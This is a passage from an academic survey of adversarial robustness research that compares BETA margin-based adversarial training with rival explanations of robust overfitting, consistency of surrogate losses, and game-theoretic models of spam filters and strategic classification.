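1. For every wrong class $j$, draw a random starting change $\delta_j$ from the attack set.
2. Compute the gradient of $M_j$ with respect to the pixels and move $\delta_j$ in the direction that raises it, using a standard optimiser such as RMSprop.
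3. Project $\delta_j$ back into the attack set and the valid pixel range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times for every wrong class.
5. Return the $\delta_j$ with the largest margin.

BETA-AT, the training method, runs BETA on each image, computes the cross-entropy on the attacked image and updates the model to reduce it.

The defender's update treats the attack as fixed. Danskin's theorem no longer justifies this, because the attacker is not maximising the defender's loss. With two classes, treating the attack as fixed is still correct, because cross-entropy rises with the only margin and the same attack maximises both. With more classes, the attack's response to the new parameters also changes the margins of the other wrong classes, and the update ignores this effect. The effect matters little if one wrong class has nearly all the remaining probability, or if most pixel changes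 have already reached their limits. The experiments do not measure the effect.

BETA-AT also discards all but one of the attacks it computes. In an appendix, Robey, Cevher and colleagues propose a smoothed version that trains on every attack, with weights

$$\lambda_j = \frac{e^{\mu M_j}}{\sum_{k\ne y} e^{\mu M_k}},$$

where a larger $\mu$ concentrates the weight on the strongest attack. If two attacks have margins of 1.0 and 0.9 and $\mu = 10$, they get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. This could help with the near-ties that make single-attack training unreliable, but the published results cover only the unsmoothed version.

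Mianjy and Arora had earlier given the attacker a different loss in two-class problems. Let $\alpha$ be the score in favour of the correct label, so that the defender's loss is $\ln(1+e^{-\alpha})$. Their attacker maximises the reflected loss, $-\ln(1+e^{\alpha})$, which is never above the error count. Both losses rise as $\alpha$ falls, so the same attack maximises both, but their slopes differ. At $\alpha = 10$, where the model is confidently correct, the slope is about 0.00005 for the ordinary loss and nearly 1 for the reflected loss. An attacker that uses plain gradient steps therefore makes progress on the reflected loss where it would barely move on the ordinary one. Mianjy and Arora used this property to prove that the attack converges during the training of two-layer networks.

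### BETA as an attack

A defender can use BETA to test a finished model as well as train one. Robey, Cevher and colleagues ran it for 30 steps on nine highly ranked RobustBench models. Robust accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher under BETA than under AutoAttack, and BETA was about five times as fast on average.

However, AutoAttack already contains a version of Auto-PGD that targets one wrong class at a time. With the same 30 steps and no extra restarts, this version matched BETA on one of the nine models and found slightly more errors on the other eight. The speed comparison also overstates BETA's advantage, because part of AutoAttack's running time goes to attacks meant for models with misleading gradients.

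The idea of running a separate attack for each wrong class is also older. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) proposed it under the name MultiTargeted and compared it with an attack that climbs $\max_{j\ne y} M_j$ as a single loss. Both approaches have the same maximum, but climbing the single loss can lead the search away from it.

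Their simplest example has three classes and a single number as input. Increasing the input raises one wrong class's score, but never enough to cause an error. Decreasing it raises the other wrong class's score and causes an error at the edge of the attack set. An attack on the single loss follows whichever wrong class is ahead at its random starting point, so two attempts succeed only 75% of the time. MultiTargeted, which targets each wrong class once, always succeeds. On a million random linear classifiers with three classes, two attempts with the single loss found 96.16% of the possible errors, and MultiTargeted found all of them.

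Gowal and colleagues proved that MultiTargeted finds the best attack on any linear classifier with a convex attack set. Robey, Cevher and colleagues present their result as an extension to arbitrary classifiers, but it concerns the exact maximum of the margins rather than what a search finds. It shows that this maximum reveals whether an error exists, and it doesn't guarantee that BETA finds the maximum in a neural network.

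The advantage of MultiTargeted over single-loss attacks depends on how close to linear the network is around each image. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy was 44.05% under MultiTargeted and 44.51% under the best tuned single-loss attack with the same amount of computation. On their MNIST network, which is less linear, the single-loss attack was stronger because restarts mattered more than the choice of loss. It reduced robust accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% under MultiTargeted.

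The attacker's loss can also change which defence looks better. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 16/255, a network with extra noise-removing layers looked more robust than a plain one under ordinary PGD attacks, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

An attacker with a limited number of steps needs a loss that matches its goal and is easy to maximize, but matching the goal does not always make the loss easier to maximize. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared PGD attacks on several published models and found that the margin loss was the most reliable on average, though cross-entropy sometimes did better. Combining cross-entropy with a margin-type loss in one run produced a stronger attack than either loss alone.

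### BETA-AT as a defence

Robey, Cevher and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with image changes of up to 8/255. For each method, they tested the last checkpoint and the one that did best on held-out images. In the table, the number after each method is the number of attack steps in training. MART is a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently.

| Training | Clean, best | 10-step PGD, best | 10-step PGD, last | Auto-PGD, best | Auto-PGD, last |
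|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 | 83.71% | 46.74% | 39.90% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES, 10 | 81.64% | 47.85% | 42.31% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| MART, 10 | 78.80% | 49.08% | 41.12% | 45.00% | 42.90% |
| BETA-AT, 5 | 87.02% | 44.02% | 43.22% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA-AT, 10 | 85.37% | 45.67% | 45.39% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA-AT, 20 | 82.11% | 49.96% | 48.67% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

BETA-AT is clearly better than PGD training at the last checkpoint. Against a ten-step PGD attack, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell by 6.84 points between its best and last checkpoints, while the accuracy of the network trained with ten-step BETA-AT fell by 0.28 points.

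The size of this advantage depends on the attack. Auto-PGD is normally stronger than ten-step PGD, but the last PGD-trained checkpoint scored higher under Auto-PGD (42.62%) than under ten-step PGD (39.90%), so the Auto-PGD figure must overstate its robustness. Under Auto-PGD alone, PGD training lost only 1.74 points.

At the best checkpoint, BETA-AT improves little on PGD training. With ten steps, its accuracy under Auto-PGD is almost the same. Its lowest accuracy under any attack in the experiment is 44.32%, compared with 43.64% for PGD training, and its accuracy on unaltered images is 1.7 points higher. With twenty steps, BETA-AT is about one point more robust than PGD training under Auto-PGD, but less accurate on unaltered images.

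These small gains require much more computation. A ten-step attack on CIFAR-10 takes 10 gradient computations per image with PGD and 90 with BETA, because there are nine wrong classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, BETA would take 9,990. A defender could reduce this by targeting only the few wrong classes with the highest scores, as Gowal and colleagues did in some of their tests. A defender who can set aside a validation set and use it to choose the best checkpoint gets most of the same benefit from ordinary PGD training.

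*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) had already paired a margin attacker with a cross-entropy defender, and the result was worse than standard adversarial training. It used a larger network on CIFAR-10 and a single margin loss instead of one attack per class. The pairing seemed to help under a 40-step margin attack, where robust accuracy rose from 53.87% to 54.72%. Under a stronger set of attacks, however, robust accuracy fell from 50.80% to 48.79%. With 500,000 additional training images, the drop was larger, from 58.41% to 55.18%.

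The network had learned to make its gradients less useful to the attack used in training, a failure called gradient masking. BETA-AT with ten steps shows no clear sign of it, since its best checkpoint scored 45.22% under 40-step PGD and 44.32% under Auto-PGD. Searching each class separately may prevent gradient masking, but nobody has shown this by comparing the two kinds of margin attack in otherwise identical training runs.

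Giving the players different losses can also help without a margin. In the same 2020 experiments, a TRADES defender reached 51.91% when the attacker used the TRADES penalty and 52.76% when it used cross-entropy. With the additional images, the TRADES penalty did better, at 59.45% against 58.98% for cross-entropy. The best pairing of losses depends on the data, and the theoretical argument for the margin does not predict it.

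### Rival explanations of robust overfitting

The decline after the best checkpoint is called robust overfitting. Accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images falls. It usually begins when the defender lowers the learning rate partway through training. Robey, Cevher and colleagues attribute it to the attacker's use of cross-entropy and claim the right formulation is enough to solve it.

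Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) offer a different explanation in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*. They kept the cross-entropy attack and varied the learning rate. Robust overfitting began as soon as they cut the learning rate, whenever they did so, and larger cuts made it worse. It did not appear before the end of training when they made no cut, so a cross-entropy attacker alone is not enough to cause it.

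They argue that cutting the learning rate upsets a balance between the two players. On their account, a smaller learning rate lets the model fit finer details, so it can memorise the attacked training images instead of learning features that withstand attack. To test this, they saved attacked images that the model misclassified at epoch 60 and showed them to later versions. Those versions classified fewer than 25% of the images correctly without a cut and most of them correctly with one, but robustness on test images did not improve after the cut.

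The memorised details then make new images easier to attack. Suppose an attack during training adds faint cat-like patterns to a picture of a dog, and the model memorises the result as "dog". The model has learned to associate some cat-like patterns with dogs, so an attacker can make it mistake a cat for a dog by strengthening patterns that the cat picture already contains. If this is right, training errors that mistake one class for another should predict new test errors in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between the two grew steadily after the cut and stayed near zero without one.

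They also found that robust overfitting was worst with changes of up to about 10/255. Weaker attacks gave the model little to memorise, and stronger ones gave it more than it could memorise.

Their method, ReBAT, uses a smaller cut in the learning rate and penalises the model for disagreeing with a running average of its earlier versions. The attacker still maximises cross-entropy. On a PreActResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack was:

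| Training | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.51% | 42.31% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 49.89% | 43.83% |
| ReBAT | 51.13% | 51.22% |

ReBAT removed robust overfitting and improved the best checkpoint by 3.6 points without changing the attacker's loss. Its scores are not directly comparable with BETA-AT's because Robey, Cevher and colleagues used a different training recipe. But ordinary PGD training of a similar network in the ReBAT comparison scored higher under the full AutoAttack than any BETA-AT network did under Auto-PGD alone, which makes BETA-AT's results less impressive.

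The two explanations could both be true. BETA searches for nine attacks per image and keeps the strongest, and Wang and colleagues found that a stronger attacker after the cut also reduced robust overfitting. BETA-AT might therefore work by restoring the balance between the players. A fair test would give PGD nine restarts with cross-entropy, to match BETA's computation, and compare the last checkpoints. If the decline disappeared, the extra search would explain BETA-AT's stability better than the change of loss.

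### Which losses are consistent under attack

Even with a perfect attacker, the defender would still be minimising a surrogate loss instead of the error rate. A surrogate loss is consistent if driving its average to the lowest possible value always does the same to the error rate. For two classes, write $\phi(\alpha)$ for the loss when the score in favour of the correct label is $\alpha$. In ordinary classification, a convex loss is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at zero. The logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-\alpha})$, which is cross-entropy for two classes, meets this condition.

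Under attack, the condition is stricter. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that a loss is consistent for every data distribution exactly when

$$\inf_\alpha\; \tfrac12\big(\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)\big) \;<\; \phi(0).$$

The left side is the lowest average loss on an input whose two labels are equally likely. The condition requires some nonzero score to have a lower average loss than a score of zero. The logistic loss fails it, since its average is 1.13 at a score of 2 and 0.69 at zero. Every convex loss fails, because the average of a convex function at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ is never below its value at zero. A loss that levels off for wrong answers can satisfy the condition. For example, if the loss is 1 for a score of zero and for all wrong answers, and falls to 0 for confident correct answers, then a confident choice has an average loss of 1/2, compared with 1 for a score of zero.

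Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, describes a classifier whose worst-case convex loss is close to the minimum even though the attacker can make it misclassify every input. Two equally common classes are both spread evenly over the same ball, whose radius equals the attacker's limit. The classifier gives every point a score of $1/n$ for the first class, except the centre, where the score is $-1/n$. The attacker can cause an error on any first-class input by moving it to the centre, and on any second-class input by moving it away from the centre. With $n = 100$, the worst-case logistic loss is 0.698, compared with a minimum of 0.693, and it gets closer to the minimum as $n$ grows. A classifier that always chooses the first class would have an error rate of only 50%.

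BETA-AT has the same weakness. With two classes, the attack with the largest margin also has the highest cross-entropy, so BETA-AT reduces to standard adversarial training. Changing the attacker's loss fixes the conflict between several wrong classes but not this problem with the defender's loss.

Such failures need unusual data. If the data have a probability density, a convex loss with a negative slope at zero fails only when the most robust classifier is not essentially unique. This happens when even an optimal attack leaves a region of inputs where both labels are equally likely. Frank also bounded the excess error rate in better cases. If some classifier makes no errors under attack, the excess error rate is at most 1.44 times the excess logistic loss. If an optimal attack leaves one label at least 90% likely at every point, the factor is about 2.7. In these cases, a defender who nearly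 minimizes the usual loss also nearly achieves the best robust error rate.

Theorists disagreed about how far the problem extends. Consistency concerns averages over a whole distribution, while calibration, a related property, concerns the loss at each input separately. The two coincide for ordinary classification but not under attack. According to Robey, Cevher and colleagues, two groups claimed that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers under attack, but Awasthi and colleagues disputed this in 2021 and extended the analysis beyond linear models.

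Most of these results cover two-class problems, but some recent work handles more classes. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves bounds for smoothed adversarial versions of a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. Its bounds apply to a chosen set of models, whereas classical consistency considers all possible classifiers, and no real network architecture can represent all of them.

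Consistency concerns the lowest possible loss, but a defender usually has to choose between imperfect models. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) asked which losses always rank two models in the same order as robust accuracy does. They proved that the only ones are positive multiples of the error count, plus a constant for each label. Cross-entropy and margin losses fail because they assign different losses to different correct answers. The result covers attackers with the standard limit on each input and those with a limit on the average change, who can change some inputs more if they change others less.

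The ten-class example shows how large the reversal can be. Suppose one model gives output A on every attacked image and another gives output B. The first has 100% robust accuracy and a loss of 2.21. The second has 0% robust accuracy, but a defender who compares losses would choose it because its loss is 0.71.

Trained networks rarely behave this strangely, but Le and colleagues found pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers in which the one with lower cross-entropy under their attacks had the higher error rate. A defender can limit this risk by using cross-entropy only to compute gradients and choosing between finished models or checkpoints by their robust accuracy on held-out images.

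## Attackers with profits and costs of their own

BETA-AT gives the attacker a better loss, but its attacker still tries to cause as many errors as possible, whereas a spammer wants sales. To get past a filter, the spammer can remove suspicious words or add harmless ones, but these changes take effort and can make the message less persuasive. A standard attack set leaves out these drawbacks because it rules out some changes and puts no penalty on the rest.

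### A spammer's calculation

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that a classifier can get worse quickly after deployment as an adversary learns to defeat it. The only remedy at the time was to keep rebuilding the classifier by hand. Dalvi and colleagues instead treated classification as a game and looked for the classifier that does best against the adversary's optimal strategy. In their spam experiments, this approach could greatly outperform a filter trained in the usual way.

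A game of this kind needs a price for each change. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, use a simple one. If $x^a$ is the message the spammer would ideally send, then sending $x$ instead costs

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|,$$

where $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit. If a delivered message earns $V$, the spammer's best response is to find the cheapest version that gets through and send it if it costs less than $V$.

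Suppose a spammer has to lower a message's spam score by 3 points to get it past a filter. Removing the sales pitch lowers the score by 3 but costs 6, because fewer readers will buy. Adding a harmless word lowers it by 1 and costs 1. The spammer therefore adds three harmless words if delivery earns more than 3. If delivery earns 5, the provider can stop this attack by changing the filter so that each harmless word lowers the score by only half a point. The spammer could still get through by adding six words, but that would cost 6, which is more than delivery earns.

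Lowd and Meek object that Dalvi and colleagues unrealistically assume an attacker with perfect knowledge of the classifier. This assumption is safe in a min-max problem, because an attacker who knows less can't do more harm, but it isn't always safe when the attacker and defender have separate objectives. A spammer who misjudges the filter may pick an attack that earns less and hurts the provider more than the spammer's best response would.

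### When both sides choose at once

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, modelled a filter and its senders as two players who choose at the same time. One player chooses the filter's weights $w$. The other stands for all senders, legitimate and abusive, and turns each past email $x_i$ into a new version $\dot x_i$. The filter blocks an email if its score $w^\top \dot x_i$ is positive. In the version called Nash logistic regression, the filter's designer minimises

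$$J_F(w,\dot x) = \sum_{i=1}^n c_i \ln\!\big(1+e^{-y_i w^\top \dot x_i}\big) + \frac{\rho_F}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

while the senders minimise

$$J_S(w,\dot x) = \sum_{i=1}^n s_i \ln\!\big(1+e^{w^\top \dot x_i}\big) + \frac{\rho_S}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\|\dot x_i - x_i\|^2.$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate email, and the positive numbers $c_i$ and $s_i$ measure how much each email matters to the two sides. The filter designer's loss increases with errors and with large weights. The senders' loss increases with blocked emails and with changes to their emails, and a larger $\rho_S$ means a larger penalty for changes.

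The defender and the senders want opposite scores for a spam email, but they have the same loss for a legitimate email because both want it to arrive. The game also differs from a zero-sum game because the senders have costs.

Since neither side sees the other's choice, Brückner and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium. It helps the designer only if there is exactly one. With two equilibria, each side might play its part of a different one, and the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. They proved that at least one equilibrium exists if the losses are smooth and convex, the penalties are strongly convex and both sides choose from bounded convex sets. Three more conditions rule out a second equilibrium:

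- The two losses have the same second derivative at every score, as the logistic losses above do.
- The penalties are strong enough. For Nash logistic regression this means $\rho_F\rho_S \ge n\sum_i c_i s_i$, or simply $\rho_F\rho_S \ge 1$ if all emails matter equally.
- Either each email is equally important to both sides, or the cost of changing one email does not depend on the changes to the others.

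The condition on the penalties makes practical sense. If senders can easily change their emails, future emails may look very different from the training data, so the filter should not put large weights on patterns in that data. In tests from random starting points, the algorithms still reached a single equilibrium when the product $\rho_F\rho_S$ was as low as a quarter of the required value. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

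The theorem replaces one in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) after Kanzow found a flaw in the earlier proof.

### When the filter comes first

Spammers can often test messages against a filter before sending them in bulk. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, argued that the filter's designer may then be unwise to play the Nash equilibrium, as may also be true if there are several equilibria or the spammer does not act rationally. They kept each side's own objective but had the filter move first, as the Stackelberg leader. When several responses were equally good for the spammer, they assumed it would choose the one worst for the filter (the pessimistic rule).

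Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when everything in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer made this one manageable by assuming that senders can move an email to any point in the space of features. Setting the gradient of $J_S$ to zero then gives

$$\dot x_i = x_i + \tau_i w, \qquad \tau_i = -\frac{n s_i}{\rho_S}\,\ell_S'\big(w^\top x_i + \tau_i\|w\|^2\big),$$

where $\ell_S'$ is the slope of the senders' loss. The senders move every email directly against the filter's weights, so a single number $\tau_i$ describes the change to an email, however many features it has. A standard solver can then search for a good $w$, although it may find only a local optimum. Since each email has only one best response in feature space, the tie-breaking rule no longer matters.

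The assumption is a poor fit for raw word features, because no email contains half a word.

A case with one email and one feature shows how much the order of play and the costs matter. The spam email has $x = 2$, the filter's loss is $2 - w\dot x + w^2/2$, and the spammer minimises $w\dot x + (\dot x - 2)^2/2$. The spammer's best response is $\dot x = 2 - w$, which gives the email a score of $w(2-w)$. Raising $w$ from 1 to 2 would double the score of the unaltered email, but it lowers the score after the spammer's response from 1 to 0. The designer's choice depends on the assumption about the spammer:

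| Assumption | Weight $w$ | Email after the actual response | Filter's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spammer changes nothing | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| The spammer makes the most harmful change of up to 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Both choose at once (Nash) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| The filter comes first | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Against the naive filter, the spammer changes the email by 2. A designer who treats every change of that size as free sets the weight to zero. But the spammer makes such a large change only because the naive filter's weight is so large, and would make a smaller change against a smaller weight.

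Costs alone don't always take a game outside min-max, however. Suppose the designer subtracts the spammer's cost from the filter's loss and solves

$$\min_w\max_{\dot x}\Big[2 - w\dot x + \tfrac12 w^2 - \tfrac12(\dot x-2)^2\Big].$$

The solution is $w = 1$, the same as the Nash equilibrium. When both sides choose at the same time, the designer's choice cannot affect what the spammer spends, so subtracting that cost does not change the designer's best response. If the designer chooses the filter first, its weights affect the spammer's spending, and this min-max problem counts that spending as a benefit to the designer. The designer then ends up with a loss of 1.5 instead of 1.33.

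### Results on real email

Brückner and colleagues tested the simultaneous game on four email collections, the largest of which held 169,612 emails from a provider. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails from the oldest part of a collection, then tested it on 20 consecutive blocks of later emails.

For comparison they trained ordinary support vector machines (SVMs), a standard kind of linear classifier, and a worst-case SVM. The worst-case attacker could delete up to 25 words from each spam email and chose the most harmful deletions. The table counts the test blocks, out of 80, in which one filter was significantly better or worse than another:

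| Filter | Against ordinary SVM | Against worst-case SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression | 57 better, 8 worse | 57 better, 5 worse |
| Nash SVM | 65 better, 2 worse | 57 better, 3 worse |
| Worst-case SVM | 20 better, 30 worse | – |

The worst-case filter performed worse than the ordinary SVM more often than it performed better, so on these emails preparing for the wrong attack was often worse than not preparing for any.

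The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate objectives, because the attackers could also make different changes to the emails. The worst-case attacker could only delete words, and deleted 24.8 per spam email in the provider's collection. The senders in Nash logistic regression deleted 31.2 and added 22.5. Real spammers also add harmless words, so training against a worst-case attacker who could do the same might have produced a better filter.

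In another experiment, Brückner and colleagues tested how much it matters whether the prediction about the senders is right. They altered emails exactly as the Nash equilibrium predicts and compared Nash logistic regression with ordinary logistic regression. They scored the filters by F-measure, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of blocked emails that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks.

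| Collection | Emails | Ordinary | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | Unchanged | 0.957 | 0.924 |
| Email provider | Changed as predicted | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | Unchanged | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Mailing lists | Changed as predicted | 0.958 | 0.976 |

On the provider's emails, the Nash filter gains 0.013 if the senders respond and loses 0.033 if they don't, so it has the higher expected score only if the chance of a response is above about 72%. On the mailing lists the threshold is about 14%.

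The advantage over ordinary filters was greatest with small and medium-sized training sets and shrank with larger ones. Training was also slow, and one of the two algorithms took up to 150 times as long as an ordinary filter. A large provider with plenty of recent email may therefore gain more from frequent retraining.

Brückner (2012) reports in *Prediction Games* that filters from both the simultaneous game and the version in which the filter is chosen first beat the existing methods in most cases.

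### The cost that nobody can observe

A defender rarely knows the attacker's payoffs, and the email experiments show how hard they are to estimate. Brückner and colleagues tried to find the cost parameter $\rho_S$ by training on the 2,000 oldest emails and checking the result on the next 2,000. The parameter had almost no effect on performance there, but a much stronger effect on later emails. The newest emails available for tuning were still too different from those the filter would face, so the researchers fixed $\rho_S$ at 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash SVM.

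But a designer may not need the exact cost. In the example with one email, let the spammer's cost be $\rho(\dot x-2)^2/2$, so that the best response is $\dot x = 2 - w/\rho$. If the filter comes first, its loss is

$$2 - 2w + w^2\Big(\frac1\rho+\frac12\Big).$$

For any nonzero weight, this loss rises as the attacker's cost $\rho$ falls. A designer who knows only that $\rho$ is between 0.5 and 2 can therefore prepare for 0.5, which gives $w = 0.4$ and a loss of at most 1.6. If $\rho$ turns out to be 1, the loss is 1.44, which is slightly worse than the 1.33 of a designer who knew $\rho$ but better than the 2 of one who treated all changes of up to 2 as free.

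This approach replaces a single guess with an uncertainty set, a range of possibilities the designer wants to guard against. Its guarantee holds only inside that range. If $\rho$ is really 0.1, the loss at $w = 0.4$ is 2.88, and a weight of zero would have been better.

### Pessimistic models of spam

Later work returned to the assumption that senders have a single best response. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, dropped it, along with the requirement that the spammer's problem be convex. Their spammer does not edit existing emails, but chooses how often each of 1,000 words appears in newly generated spam. The entry for word $j$ in message $i$ is

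$$G_{ij} = \tfrac12\Big[1+\tanh\big(\alpha_j(u_{ij}-\beta_j)\big)\Big],$$

where $u_{ij}$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that stays fixed during training. If $\alpha_j$ is large, the entry is close to 1 when $u_{ij}$ exceeds $\beta_j$ and close to 0 otherwise. For $\beta_j$ between 0 and 1, the word therefore appears in a share of about $1-\beta_j$ of the messages. Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can vary smoothly, gradient methods work even though words are either present or absent.

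The filter minimises its logistic loss $F$ on real and generated emails together. The spammer minimises $f$, the logistic loss on the generated emails with the labels swapped. Benfield and colleagues write the spammer's problem as a value-function constraint. With $\phi = (\alpha,\beta)$, they derive the conditions

$$\nabla_w F = 0, \qquad \nabla_\phi F - \lambda\nabla_\phi f = 0, \qquad \nabla_\phi f = 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

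With 1,000 words, these are 5,000 equations in 3,001 unknowns. The paper solves them approximately with the Levenberg–Marquardt method, a standard way to reduce the sum of squared errors. A solution meets conditions that an optimum must satisfy, but may not be an optimum.

Benfield and colleagues used two collections, one of 68,338 emails and one of about 3.2 million genuine and fake Amazon reviews. They trained on the 2,000 oldest items in each and tested on later years. On the emails, their filter generally did no better than ordinary logistic regression until 2001, and often did worse, but it did clearly better in later years. At least one setting of the filter also beat Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 model every year from 2003 on. On the reviews, the 2011 model did better from 2004 to 2006, but at least one setting of the new filter matched or beat it from 2007 on.

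The setting was the amount of generated spam added, measured as a percentage of the real spam in the training set. Adding 5% or 7.5% gave the best results, while 25% gave the worst results on every year's emails except 2003's. A provider has to choose this amount before seeing future emails, so the results for "at least one setting" overstate the performance it could expect.

The model is also closer to min-max than its description suggests. Benfield and colleagues prove that the spammer can have several best responses, but their proof uses two settings of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that generate the same message, so the tie does not affect the filter and gives no reason for pessimism. The model also has no penalty for changing messages. Because the spammer can set every word's frequency freely, it does best by filling all its messages with words that lower the spam score and leaving out every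 word that raises it, which is also what harms the filter most.

At its limit, this strategy produces lists of innocent words that sell nothing. In practice the solver stopped earlier, at a point that depended heavily on where it started. Starting from the word frequencies of real emails in the training set was most reliable. The choice of starting point thus partly replaced the usual penalty on changes.

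Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, addressed the problem directly by limiting how far each message can move. They represent a message as a vector $x$ computed by BERT, a language model, and require

$$\frac{x\cdot x^0}{\|x\|\,\|x^0\|} \ge \delta,$$

where $x^0$ is the original message. The left side is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. In their example, a scam message warns that an account "has been compromised" and asks the reader to click. A version saying that the account "is in danger" has a similarity of 0.992 to the original and gets past a simple filter. A string of random letters has a similarity of only 0.735, but evades the filter even more successfully. A limit of 0.9 would allow the rewording and exclude the nonsense.

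The problem here is exactly min-max, because changes within each message's limit carry no penalty and the spammer's loss on a message falls whenever the filter's loss on it rises. The improvement over the 2024 model comes from a better attack set.

An attack set defined by cosine similarity does not limit the length of a vector. If some allowed direction has a negative spam score, an attacker can lower the score without limit by making the vector longer, although the longer vector may not correspond to any real message.

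In tests on emails and Amazon reviews, the restricted model beat ordinary logistic regression in every test year and performed best most consistently on the reviews. But Benfield and colleagues searched over several settings and reported the best classifier for each year, which again favours their method, so typical gains were probably smaller. When they varied the number of messages the attacker could change from 1 to 10, the scores over all test years differed from the ordinary classifier's by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.0214, so no single year can have differed by more than about two points on a 100-point scale.

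The clearer benefit was that results varied much less across 100 random starting points than they did with the unrestricted model. The loosest limit, 0.9, consistently had the worst median performance, which fits the view that too much freedom makes the simulated spammer unrealistic.

### When some users want the right answer

The email game of Brückner and colleagues includes legitimate senders as well as spammers. In the provider's collection, Nash logistic regression predicts that at equilibrium senders add 0.7 words and delete 1.0 per legitimate email, compared with 22.5 and 31.2 per spam email. Legitimate senders have little reason to change their email because the filter is already trained to let it through, so the difference arises without an explicit rule to leave legitimate email alone.

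Strategic classification studies this mixture of shared and conflicting interests. Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters (2016) wrote an influential early paper on it, *Strategic Classification*. In the standard setting, people pay to change their features in order to get a favourable decision, such as a loan, a job or a university place. A person with features $x$ chooses

$$x' \in \arg\max_{z}\,\big[h(z) - c(x,z)\big],$$

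where $h(z)$ is 1 for a favourable decision and 0 otherwise, and $c(x,z)$ is the cost of the change. As Ehrenberg and colleagues put it, unqualified people act against the system, while qualified ones cooperate with it.

Suppose applicants with a credit score of at least 5 will repay a loan and others won't, and each applicant will pay to raise their score by up to 2 points, which doesn't make them more likely to repay. If the bank approves everyone with a score of at least 5, applicants who started between 3 and 5 also get loans. If the bank announces a threshold of 7 instead, only applicants who started at 5 or more will reach it, and every decision is correct.

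A min-max defender would miss this solution because it would assume that any score can move by 2 points in whichever direction causes an error. With a threshold of 5, it would count errors on unreliable applicants scoring between 3 and 5 and reliable ones between 5 and 7. With a threshold of 7, it would count errors on reliable applicants between 5 and 9. If scores are evenly spread, both thresholds look equally bad. This calculation is wrong because reliable applicants would not lower their own scores to be refused.

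The higher threshold makes reliable applicants between 5 and 7 spend money to get a loan they deserve. It also works only if the bank correctly estimates how large an increase applicants will pay for. If they will pay for only 1 point, the bank refuses reliable applicants between 5 and 6. If they will pay for 3, it approves unreliable ones between 4 and 5.

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) studied a generalised version that covers other mixtures of interests, ranging from users who want the system to be accurate, and whose changes can therefore help it, to users who all work against it, as in adversarial training. Most research in this field considers linear classifiers that choose between two decisions using tables of numerical features, so it doesn't apply directly to image classifiers.

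### Sets of possible incentives

Ehrenberg and colleagues applied the idea to image classifiers with many classes. The attacker in their model can make any change in the usual attack set without penalty, but gains only from some errors. For example, someone who tampers with a stop sign may gain a lot if cars read it as "yield" and nothing if they read it as another order to stop. A seller on a marketplace wants a product to look more expensive, not cheaper. The defender may not know the attacker's payoffs exactly, but may be able to limit them to a set $U$. Strategic training then prepares for the worst payoff function in $U$ instead of the worst possible one. If $U$ contains only the payoff function that gives the attacker nothing for any error, strategic training is the same as ordinary training. A smaller $U$ makes the model's task easier, but makes it more likely that the real attacker's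 payoffs fall outside it.

If the attacker gains equally from any label in a target set $T(y)$, the training attack looks for

$$\hat\delta = \arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\,\max_{j\in T(y)} p_j(x+\delta),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to label $j$. The defender then trains on the attacked image with its correct label. In one batch in ten on average, or for one image in ten, a defender could use a random target instead, and Ehrenberg and colleagues did this image by image to stabilise training.

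With ten classes and one target for each, the attacker could have any of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, payoff functions. But the worst target for a dog does not depend on the target for a truck, so the defender needs to check at most nine targets for each image. If the defender believes only that the attacker wants animals classified as vehicles or vehicles as animals, it can train against one attacker who gains from every such error. This attacker is at least as harmful as any other in the set, so training takes about as long as ordinary adversarial training.

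When the defender knew the attacker's single target for each class, strategic training of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 gave accuracy under attack about 6 to 10 points higher on average than adversarial training did. The gain was largest against the attackers that adversarial training already resisted best. It fell to about 3 points when each class had many targets, because the attacker was then almost fully adversarial.

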